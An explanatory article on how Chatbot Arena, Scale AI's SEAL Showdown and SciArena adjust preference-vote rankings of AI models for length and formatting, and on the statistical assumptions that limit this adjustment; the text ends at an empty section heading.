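# Limits of regression adjustment for style as a correction for rater bias

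## Preference votes, rater bias and regression adjustment

Regression adjustment for style is a statistical correction to vote-based rankings of AI models. A rater, who may be a person or an AI model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt without knowing which models wrote them and picks the better one. A regression then turns many thousands of these votes into one score per model. Raters tend to favour answers that are longer, better formatted or warmer, regardless of quality. To correct for this, an analyst measures some of these features, such as the number of words or bullet points, includes them in the regression, and treats each model's adjusted score as its strength.

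### From a battle to a rating

Chatbot Arena, a free public website, is among the most cited sources of such rankings. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in 2023, and the project later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for a few turns before voting that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count towards the ranking if the visitor already knew the names. Each comparison, from prompt to vote, is called a battle. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes the platform, reports about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.

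Visitors get no grading instructions, because Chiang and colleagues thought it too difficult to hold so many strangers to one scale. They asked only which answer visitors preferred, and there is decent evidence that this was a sensible choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month on the same pair, so people's idea of an acceptable answer was clearly changing. But in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. This stability doesn't show that the comparisons were accurate, because a constant bias toward long answers among all raters would also produce no trend.

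To get from votes to ratings, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each AI model a single number for its strength. Write β for that number. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

If A and B have equal strengths, each wins half the time. As A's lead grows, the probability that A wins approaches 1 but never reaches it. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between ratings matter.

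Leaderboards present these numbers on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 400-point lead therefore corresponds to winning about 91% of battles, and a 100-point lead to winning 64%. Gaps between real models are often much smaller. LMSYS's December 2023 blog post *Chatbot Arena* lists 16 models, with GPT-4-Turbo first at 1217 points and the next model at 1153. With that 64-point lead, GPT-4-Turbo would win about 59% of battles against the runner-up.

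The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. With these strengths, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the same number of wins gives a model a higher strength if its opponents were strong. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and it reweights the votes because the site does not show all pairs equally often. Before December 2023, the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This makes sense for people, who improve and decline, but most AI models on the site are fixed versions. Since the full record of votes was also available, LMSYS switched to a method in which the order of the games doesn't matter.

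Quality does not appear anywhere in this calculation. The strength β summarises which answers people picked, for whatever reason they picked them.

### Rater bias

Rater bias is a systematic tendency of raters to reward a feature by more than it adds to the quality of the answer. For example, a rater who prefers a longer answer because it includes a step that the reader needed shows no bias, but any extra credit the rater gives for length alone is bias.

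Raters who sometimes press the wrong button at random blur the gaps between models but favour none of them, and collecting more votes makes the ranking clearer. More votes do not remove the effect of a shared taste for headings. The rating instead converges on a number that combines quality and headings, and the confidence interval around that number shrinks. Even a slight taste can matter. If attractive formatting lets one of two equally good models win 57% of their battles, the formula gives it a lead of 49 points. In LMSYS's table of December 2023, 49 points separated the models in third and fourteenth place.

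Seeing rater bias directly requires answers whose quality is known in advance. For *Style Over Substance* (COLING 2025), Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji assembled machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Some contained factual errors, while others were too short or had grammatical errors. Crowd workers, expert annotators and language models compared the answers, and Wu and Aji converted their verdicts into Elo ratings. Answers with factual errors rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. This is close to the wrong order for readers who want information, since they can get it much more easily from a clumsy sentence than from a false one.

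There are at least two possible explanations for that result. Raters may care more about polish than about truth, or they may have missed the errors, since checking a fact takes more effort than noticing that an answer is short. As a remedy, Wu and Aji had the raters judge accuracy and other dimensions separately instead of giving a single overall verdict. The language models' judgments of accuracy improved significantly, but the crowd workers' did not. This fits the idea that the crowd workers had missed the errors, although it does not prove it. Either explanation has much the same consequence for a developer who wants votes, because a fluent answer with errors can beat a short one.

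One objection to the experiment is that a very short answer may deserve to lose because it leaves things out. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses a cleaner design to test AI judges. Its benchmark restyles descriptions of scientific ideas without changing the ideas, and the judges' evaluations still shift with the style. An earlier paper, *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared AI judges' preferences with separate measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation. It attributed this to the judges putting style above factuality and safety. These results can't be applied directly to human voters, but they do suggest that replacing people with models would not solve the problem.

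### What adding a covariate does

A covariate is a measured variable that an analyst adds to a regression to separate its influence from the one being studied. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post that introduced Chatbot Arena's adjustment, explains the aim with two imaginary models. Model A is accurate but terse, while Model B is weaker on substance but gives long, attractively formatted answers.

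Suppose models A and B give answers of about equal length in a quarter of their battles, and A wins 60% of these. In the other three quarters, B's answer is much longer and A wins only 40%. Overall, A wins 45% of the battles. Raw ratings come from a regression that includes only the models' identities, with no style covariates. This regression uses only the overall record, so it places A 35 points below B.

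The regression can now include a variable that records whether B's answer was longer. A's odds are 3 to 2 when the answers are equally long and 2 to 3 when B's is longer, so greater length appears to multiply B's odds by 2.25. That factor becomes the style coefficient, the fitted weight of the feature in the vote regression. The gap between the models is then estimated from the battles of equal length, where A wins 60% of the votes, and this puts A about 70 points ahead. The order of the models has reversed, although the votes are the same. The new figures are called adjusted ratings, and they estimate how the models would compare if their answers did not differ in length.

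The regression assumes that a given difference in length multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, whichever models are compared, and it estimates that factor from all the votes together. The analyst cannot simply sort battles into two groups, because there are dozens of models and the measure of length is finely graded. The same method works for any countable feature. Raters may also respond to features that the regression leaves out. The influence of those features stays in the model's rating, except where an omitted feature is correlated with an included one.

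### Three separate questions

The question "Does style adjustment work?" has at least three meanings, so it is easy to ask it in one sense and get an answer in another.

One question is whether the adjustment gives a fairer ranking of existing models, whose writing habits are fixed. An analyst can approach this by checking whether adjusted ratings agree better than raw ratings with independent evidence of quality, such as tests with known answers.

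Another question is whether the adjustment removes the incentive to please raters by means other than quality. Developers can see the score before they choose how their next model writes, so an adjustment that ranks existing models fairly may still leave this incentive in place. Suppose that raters like warmth, that the adjustment covers only length, and that all the models on the leaderboard are equally warm. Omitting warmth from the adjustment then does not distort the ranking, since warmth gives no model an advantage. But the first developer to release a warmer model will collect extra votes, and an adjustment for length will not remove them unless the warmer answers also happen to be longer.

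This worry is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With votes, the link between winning battles and writing good answers may hold fairly well while nobody is trying to win battles, and weaken once developers have a reason to try.

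The fitted coefficient is the effect of style only if it does not also pick up differences in quality. In the invented example, the regression attributed the whole factor of 2.25 to length, but B may have written better answers when it wrote longer ones. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that something the regression does not include could make an answer both longer and better. Its post gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps adds length and also helps to get the solution right. An answer can also be better because it is longer, if the additional sentences contain what the reader wanted to know.

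Suppose, with the same figures, that length itself multiplies B's odds by only 1.5, and that the rest of the 2.25 reflects real improvement in B's longer answers. Removing only the effect of length, A wins 60% of the battles with equal lengths and 50% of the others, or 52.5% overall. A's true lead is then about 17 points. The adjusted lead was 70, mostly because the adjustment also removed credit that B had earned.

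## Chatbot Arena's style control

LMSYS introduced its adjustment, called "style control", in August 2024 because of two oddities in the ranking. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was level with much larger models, and Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' anecdotal experience suggested. LMSYS thought the models' writing style might explain both. It cited as a precedent length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark that already adjusted an AI judge's verdicts for response length.

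### Measuring a difference in style

The 2024 version lists four features: the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write text) and its numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Markdown is a plain-text notation for formatting.

For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

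The division makes the difference proportional. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, which are about equally long. It gives 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, which also differ by 20 tokens, because one is twice as long as the other. It also gives 0.33 for answers of 600 and 300 tokens.

The ratio always lies between −1 and 1. If answer B has no headers, the value is 1 whether answer A has one header or ten, so the published formula makes the same adjustment in both cases. This problem rarely arises with length, because almost every answer has some words.

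LMSYS then normalises each ratio to put the four features on a common scale. Its post doesn't explain how, but normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratio varies from battle to battle. A value of 1 then means a fairly ordinary difference in that feature.

### Fitting strength and style together

Write z₁ to z₄ for the four normalised differences and c₁ to c₄ for their fitted style coefficients. The adjusted regression adds them to the gap in strength between the models:

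$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 + c_3z_3 + c_4z_4$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. Without the last four terms, the equation is the Bradley–Terry model used to compute the raw ratings. A model's adjusted rating is its β from the full equation, converted to the 400-point scale.

A computer finds all the β's and all the c's in one calculation. For battle i, let Yᵢ be 1 if the model on the left won and 0 if it lost, and let pᵢ be the probability of a win that the equation gives. The calculation chooses the strengths and coefficients that minimise

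$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[Y_i \ln p_i + (1-Y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

over all n battles. As with the raw ratings, this makes the recorded votes as probable as possible.

Fitting model strengths and style effects together matters because a model's usual length is hard to separate from its strength. If a model always wrote answers twice as long as everyone else's, its own β could account for all its extra wins, and its battles would provide little information about the effect of length. Most of that information comes from the same model writing long answers to some prompts and short ones to others, which lets the regression measure how its chance of winning changes with length.

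The size of the correction for the 600-token and 300-token answers depends on LMSYS's coefficient for length, which is 0.249, and on the standard deviation of the length ratio, which the post doesn't give. This example assumes 0.3. The normalised difference is then 0.33 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.11, and multiplying it by 0.249 gives 0.28 in log-odds, or about 48 points on the rating scale. If the two models are equally strong and their answers have the same formatting, the longer answer should win about 57% of the time, and the regression attributes that advantage to length instead of to the model. A model whose answers were always twice as long as its opponents' would lose about 48 points relative to them when LMSYS switched from raw to adjusted ratings.

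LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with the Markdown features alone and with length alone:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Since the features are normalised, their coefficients are comparable. With all four features in the regression, one standard deviation of extra length corresponds to about 43 points, and one standard deviation of extra lists to about 5. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and that the other features had second-order effects.

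That conclusion needs some care because each coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. Leaving out length raises the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111, or about 19 points per standard deviation, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer and the regression then attributes some of the effect of length to lists. Adding the Markdown features changes the length coefficient much less, from 0.267 to 0.249. None of these coefficients isolates the effect of one feature, and they would presumably change again if LMSYS added a fifth feature correlated with the first four.

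### How the ranking changed

The models' new order drew most of the attention. Chatbot Arena lets models share a rank when the votes don't show which is better, and five models shared sixth place in the raw ranking. After adjustment for all four features, they ranked 4th, 6th, 9th, 11th and 18th. The table shows four of these models, along with the leader and Claude 3 Opus.

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | All four |
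|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With style control, Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, fell twelve places in the overall ranking, and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Near the top, ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first and two experimental versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed second, but xAI's larger Grok-2 fell from 2nd to 5th and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o rose from 5th to 2nd. The three models that kept their places did not rank there only because of length and formatting. On the subset of prompts that the site classes as hard, Grok-2-mini fell from 5th to 13th, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd to a tie for first.

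Rank changes are a rough measure of style control's effect. Where many models have similar scores, a shift of a few points can move a model several places, but where scores are further apart, a larger shift may not change its rank. LMSYS's summary lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rise substantially, yet it ranks 6th overall both with and without style control and gains one place on hard prompts.

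Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only two places, but adjusting for the "second-order" Markdown features alone raised it eight. Adjusting for all four features put it between the two. Opus presumably used less formatting than its rivals, and so gained most when the formatting coefficients were large. In the Markdown-only regression, a model with one extra standard deviation each of lists, headers and bold text loses about 37 points in total. In the full regression it loses about 13 for that formatting, plus an adjustment for length. All three adjusted rankings come from the same votes, but Opus is outside the top ten in the length-only ranking and inside it in the other two.

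The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini down and Claude up, as expected from the anecdotes. This is weak evidence that the new order is closer to the models' real quality, since the same anecdotes had prompted the work. Comparing the two rankings with results on tests that have known answers would have been a better check, but the post does not do this.

### The designers' case and their caveats

LMSYS described style as part of what people prefer rather than as noise to discard, and said that one model can be better than another on more than one dimension. The raw ranking combines substance and style, while the adjusted regression scores the model and the style feature separately, so readers can decide which they care about.

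On this view, the adjusted ranking can be useful without being the correct one. Someone choosing a model to write reports may want the raw preference, formatting included, while someone feeding the output straight into another program has little use for bold text and may prefer the adjusted score. LMSYS also released votes, style measurements and code so that anyone who disagreed with the four features could try others. It suggested counting words associated with refusals, or having a model extract style features automatically.

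The LMSYS post called the method a first step and acknowledged that what counts as a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together, is to some extent a matter of interpretation. Because the analysis was only observational, LMSYS planned to add methods of causal inference and to run prospective randomised trials of length, Markdown and other features. In such a trial, the site might randomly show each visitor either a long or a short version of an answer with the same content. A difference in votes would then be due to the version.

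It is unclear whether these trials took place. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, mentions no randomised trial of length or formatting. But it mainly records new models and changes to the rankings, so it might not mention a trial that Arena published as a paper.

LMArena's later statements suggest that it never saw style control as a defence against developers who tune their models to win votes. In *Hello from LMArena*, it described style control as research into the components of preference, such as tone, helpfulness and formatting. In the same passage, it called it "a positive thing" when pre-release testing helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. This position is coherent if those preferences are worth satisfying, but it is harder to defend if voters partly reward polish that hides mistakes, as the experiments with deliberately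 flawed answers suggest.

### From extra view to default ranking

The adjusted ranking was first offered alongside the raw one and later became the default on the text leaderboard. The switch appears to date from May 2025, when the site relaunched as LMArena with a new interface, but the records are thin. The relaunch announcement, *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability*, describes style control as one of the site's features but doesn't mention a new default. The adjusted version was evidently the norm by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced an exception for the leaderboard of models that search the web. That leaderboard would return to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there and the company wanted to study them. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, still labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 the default view.

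The default matters because most readers, and probably most developers who quote a rank, use whichever ranking appears first. Once the adjusted score is the default, it is the score developers have most reason to raise.

The list of style features seems to have changed little. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, the changelog has recorded every update to the ranking method since July 2025. It lists no change to the style features, although the company has separately published a "sentiment control" for tone and emoji. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025 and found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. The 140,000 conversations released with it include token and Markdown counts for style control, much as in 2024. The changelog gives no coefficients for 2026, so 0.249 is best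 read as a 2024 figure that had probably not moved far by mid-2025. Outsiders can in principle estimate newer values from released votes using LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public ranking code, which includes the extension for style.

Arena added two other covariates to the regression in May 2026. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-to-one chats into battles partway through the conversation, and it noticed two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Each covariate represents one of these biases, and its fitted coefficient absorbs the bias just as the length coefficient absorbs the effect of length.

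The correction for screen position is easier to justify than the correction for length. An answer can't become better by appearing on the left, so any advantage it gets there is bias and the regression can safely remove it. The term for a shared company is less clear-cut, because a model may really do better when it continues a conversation in a familiar style. In LMArena's analysis of the 2025 votes, Gemini models performed better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models, which is consistent with this.

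### Two other versions of the method

Other organisations have copied the regression but chosen different variables. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into the company's own chat application. Registered users talk to a model of their choice, and the application sometimes shows a second, randomly selected model's answer beside the first and prompts them to pick the one they prefer. The regression includes a term for the model already in the conversation. It also adjusts for three style features: the differences in token count, number of Markdown elements, and loading time.

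In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. This pattern could arise if stronger models tended to write more, but preference still increased with length, formatting and loading time after the regression controlled for the models.

Rankings from September 2025 show what each feature did:

| Model | Raw rank | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
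|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Here the adjustment changed the winner from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the raw ranking, to GPT-5 Chat, which Scale AI announced as the top model. Most of Gemini's fall comes from the adjustment for length, because the Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the platform.

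OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is a strong argument for style adjustment. Scale AI showed the text as each developer's interface returned it, and o3 did not consistently format its answers in Markdown. Users therefore often compared its plain text with a rival's headings and bullet points, although a single instruction might have made o3 format its answers too. Adjusting for Markdown alone lifts o3 from 9th to 5th. The adjustments for length and loading time have the opposite effect, and with all three o3 is back at 9th.

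Adjusting for loading time is harder to justify. Slower answers won more often, even though people generally dislike waiting. Scale AI guesses that users take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but allows that something outside the regression may explain the pattern. One such factor could be the extra computation that "thinking" versions of a model do before they answer, which makes them slower. In Scale AI's data, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If part of the association between waiting and winning comes from better answers, the adjustment removes credit that the slower model earned. With loading time as the only covariate, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 drops from 2nd to 7th, while the ordinary version drops only to 4th.

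Scale AI treats manipulation as a separate problem and addresses it by restricting access to data. It does not share the votes behind the ranking with outsiders, and it withholds similar data until they are at least 60 days old. Its stated aim is to stop developers from fitting their models to the leaderboard.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with formatting before anyone votes. On the platform, researchers ask questions about the scientific literature, and two models answer from the same set of retrieved papers, with citations. The platform instructs the models to write plain text, and another language model then cleans up any remaining formatting. If neither answer contains bold text, the regression needs no coefficient for it. For formatting, this approach is more robust than regression because it doesn't require estimating how much formatting influenced the vote, but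 the clean-up could change more than the formatting.

Length is harder to remove in this way without also removing content. Zhao and colleagues used the adjusted regression to measure the influence of length in SciArena and found a coefficient of 0.141. The coefficient was about 0.25 for Chatbot Arena, 0.27 for its image counterpart and 0.33 for its web search counterpart, and they took SciArena's lower figure as a sign of less length bias and more reliable votes. They may be right, since SciArena's first 102 voters were published researchers with an hour's training. But a coefficient for a normalised feature also depends on how much that feature varies. If SciArena normalises length as Chatbot Arena does, and its answers vary less in length because they all follow one format, its coefficient would be smaller even if its voters liked long answers just as much. With the assumed standard deviation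 of 0.3 for Chatbot Arena, a standard deviation of 0.17 for SciArena would explain the whole difference between their coefficients.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same regression to citations. The coefficient was only 0.039 for the number of citations, 0.155 for citations that supported the claims next to them, and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones. The coefficient for supporting citations is slightly larger than the one for length, but few people would want to subtract it from a model's score, because well-supported claims are part of what researchers want. The regression treats length and supporting citations the same way, so the analyst has to decide which counts as style.

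## The causal assumptions in a style coefficient

Even if an analyst counts length as style, it isn't clear how much of the length coefficient comes from style. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* describes a similar problem in other fields. Researchers often write that they controlled for a variable, and conclude that it cannot have biased their results, when in fact they did not control for it.

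A style coefficient equals the effect of style on votes only if six assumptions hold. If one fails, the adjustment may over-correct, removing credit for a model's quality, or under-correct, leaving in votes that were due to style.

### Nothing else changes along with length

In a single battle, let q be the difference in quality between the two answers, z the difference in a listed feature such as length, and w the difference in an unlisted feature such as warmth. Listed features are the ones that the regression includes. Suppose that raters vote according to

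$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = q + \gamma z + \delta w$$

Here q is in log-odds, so it is the advantage A's answer would have if both answers had the same style. The true effects of the two style features are γ and δ. The analyst knows z and the vote, but not q or w.

Now take all the battles between two particular models, and write q̄, z̄ and w̄ for the average differences between their answers. On a prompt where A's lead in length is greater than usual, A's answer may also be better than usual, or warmer:

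$$q = \bar q + \kappa(z - \bar z), \qquad w = \bar w + \lambda(z - \bar z)$$

plus some random variation. κ is the amount by which quality rises with each unit of z within the models' answers, and λ is the same for the unlisted feature. Putting these into the first equation gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = \big[\bar q + \delta\bar w - (\kappa + \delta\lambda)\bar z\big] + (\gamma + \kappa + \delta\lambda)\,z$$

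The part in square brackets is the same in every battle between these two models, so their fitted strengths absorb it. The style coefficient is whatever multiplies z:

$$c = \gamma + \kappa + \delta\lambda$$

The random variation also shrinks every coefficient in a logistic regression, by about 14% if the variation has a standard deviation of one unit of log-odds. The models' strengths shrink by about the same proportion, so the calculations below omit this effect.

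Step-by-step reasoning, the example that LMSYS gave of a confounder, makes κ positive. Suppose that raters' taste for length is worth 0.15 per standard deviation and that the better reasoning in longer answers is worth another 0.10. The regression then gives a coefficient of 0.25, almost exactly the figure for Chatbot Arena. But other combinations give 0.25 too:

| Where a model writes more, its answers are | γ | κ | δλ | c | Adjusted rating of a model that always writes one standard deviation more than its rivals |
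|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No different otherwise | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | Correct |
| Better | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 17 points too low |
| Worse | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.25 | 17 points too high |
| Warmer | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 17 points too low, unless the model is also warmer than its rivals |

The votes are not enough to distinguish these cases. More votes would make the estimate of c more precise but would not show how much of it is γ.

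For length, there is less evidence than one might expect that κ is positive, which would lead to over-correction. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of AI judges, pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model. Across its 350 pairs, the correct answers averaged 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so κ may be close to zero for correctness on questions with checkable answers. Correctness is only part of quality, though, and someone asking for advice may get more out of a fuller reply. A model may also ramble when it doesn't know the answer, which would make κ negative.

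There is better evidence that unlisted style varies with length. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three language models to reply in one of 12 styles and compared each reply with a neutral one. In most cases, requests for a detailed, outgoing or expert reply produced one longer than the neutral reply more than 70% of the time. If raters like an outgoing tone, the regression will attribute some of its appeal to length. If they dislike it, δλ is negative and the length coefficient is too small.

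### Length as a path to quality

Step-by-step reasoning acts as a confounder, but length can also be a mediator, a variable through which a cause has its effect. A winter hiking packing list with twelve useful items is longer than one with six, and better because of the extra six. The formula also includes this benefit in κ, so the regression over-corrects in the same way.

The two cases differ in an experiment. If the experimenter randomly chooses which answers will be long, prompt difficulty, for example, no longer determines length and can't be a confounder. But the long answers still contain more information, so the experiment measures γ alone only if the long and short versions have the same content.

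*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found in controlled experiments that length affected AI judges through the amount of information in the answer. It splits a model's win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. On this account, much of what people call length bias is a preference for more information. The paper proposes correcting for this by comparing answers of similar length. This gives a model credit for fitting more information into the same length, but not for writing a longer answer when the reader needed one.

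*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate intended improvement from verbosity. It describes two models trained to give context, distinguish scholarly positions and avoid oversimplifying. Their answers averaged 340 and 335 words, against 152 for the baseline model, and longer answers were more likely to win. The comparison rubric explicitly prioritized completeness. The paper argues that some of the extra length may be the intended improvement, but concedes that verbosity may also have helped the models win. A length covariate would remove credit for both.

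Longer answers don't always bring this kind of benefit. In the medical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer, but the models that raters preferred tended to do worse on the safety-related parts of a rubric. In that setting, an analyst who cares about safety has much less reason to worry that adjusting for length removes something valuable.

Whether to adjust therefore depends on why length and votes are related, which can't be determined from their correlation alone. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* notes that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias as easily as remove it.

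### Errors in measuring style

Measurement error matters for length even though a computer can count tokens exactly. Raters presumably respond to how long or thorough an answer looks, and a table, a block of code and a paragraph with the same number of tokens look quite different. The token count is therefore a noisy measure of that impression, and LMSYS's capped measure of headers is even cruder.

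Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the effect of this kind of noise with ice cream sales and drownings. On hot days, people buy more ice cream and more of them drown in swimming pools. In a simulated set of 120 days, the correlation between sales and deaths was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings followed the temperature loosely. When Westfall and Yarkoni repeated the simulation 10,000 times, a spurious correlation remained after controlling for the ratings 92% of the time.

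The ratings in this example had a reliability of 0.4. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from the quantity of interest, and the rest is error. Random error in a covariate also shrinks its coefficient towards zero, multiplying it by roughly the covariate's reliability. Suppose the true effect of apparent length is γ = 0.3, the measure has a reliability of 0.7, and κ and λ are zero. The fitted coefficient is then about 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

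If a model's answers look two standard deviations longer than its rivals', it gains 2 × 0.3 = 0.60 in log-odds from raters' preference for length, and the adjustment removes 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. The remaining 0.18 equals about 31 points. Averaging over thousands of battles gives an accurate figure for the model's usual length, but it does not correct the coefficient, because the error in each battle has already shrunk it.

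Measurement error by itself therefore makes the adjustment under-correct. It can also hide an over-correction. If κ were 0.13 in this example, the coefficient would be 0.7 × 0.43, or about 0.30, which is correct only because the two errors cancel.

The false positives that Westfall and Yarkoni describe become more common as the sample grows, because a larger sample gives the test more power to detect the confounding that the noisy covariate failed to remove. A conventional significance test should produce a false positive 5% of the time. With 30,000 observations and true correlations of only 0.2, they calculate a rate of 25% at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at a reliability of 0.4. Chatbot Arena had far more than 30,000 votes by early 2024, so it could report a leftover 31 points with a narrow confidence interval.

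Better methods exist but need more information. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which represent the measurement error explicitly. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett, 2026) shows that conventional adjustment for traits like motivation gives biased effect estimates and misleading uncertainty intervals, and proposes estimating the measurement and outcome models together. For Chatbot Arena, an analyst would probably need several measures of apparent length, perhaps including reader ratings, rather than a single token count.

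### One slope for every prompt and every gap

The regression adds the same amount to the log-odds for a given difference in length, whatever the prompt and whatever else is in the answers. But how much detail people want depends on the prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect readers to like a longer answer when the prompt asks for an explanation suited to a five-year-old, and a direct answer to be enough when it asks what makes garlic spicy.

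Suppose half the prompts are open-ended, with γ = 0.5, and half are simple factual questions, with γ = 0. The regression finds a coefficient of about 0.25. A model that writes one standard deviation more than its rivals on every prompt gets roughly the right adjustment overall. If it writes that much more only on the open-ended prompts, it gains 0.5 there from length and the adjustment removes only 0.25, so it keeps the other 0.25, or 43 points, on those prompts. If it writes more only on the factual questions, the adjustment removes 43 points there even though the extra length gained it nothing.

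Bu and colleagues tested the idea on reward models, which are trained on preference votes to score answers. They labelled pairs of answers "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" according to the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. An ordinary reward model disagreed with the human preference on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones. Two methods that suppress the influence of length uniformly across prompts cut disagreement on the length-neutral pairs to 37% and 39%, but raised it on the length-sensitive pairs to 44% and 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% and 58%. A version that set the influence of length separately for each prompt reached 63%.

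This evidence is weaker than it looks. Bu and colleagues formed the groups by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so weakening a preference for length will almost automatically raise accuracy on one group and lower it on the other. Accuracy here also means agreement with human preferences, so removing a real human bias would lower it too. A comparison across forum topics such as baking and legal advice avoids the first problem. The correlation between length and human ratings varied by topic, and the prompt-specific model matched this variation more closely than a uniform correction did.

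The regression's assumption that the effect of length grows in proportion to the length gap may also be wrong. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared AI-written legal documents that differed in intended quality. The better document was nearly always the longer one. It won 64% of comparisons when the gap was at most 337 words, 71% when it was between 596 and 961 words, and 66% when it was larger. Yang and colleagues found no clear evidence that a wider gap made the longer document more likely to win, and suggest that the lawyers may have responded mainly to which document was longer. If so, a coefficient that multiplies the size of the gap under-corrects small differences and over-corrects large ones.

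If length had a single correct slope, different ways of adjusting for it should agree apart from chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tried two of them on AI judges' verdicts. One keeps only the prompts where a model's answer is within 25% of the baseline answer's length. The other fits a logistic curve for each model and estimates its win rate at equal length. With Anthropic's Haiku as the judge, Google's Flash-Lite ranked above Flash under the first method and below it under the second. But all three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B without a correction and under both methods, even though the smaller model wrote more.

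### From one model's answers to differences between models

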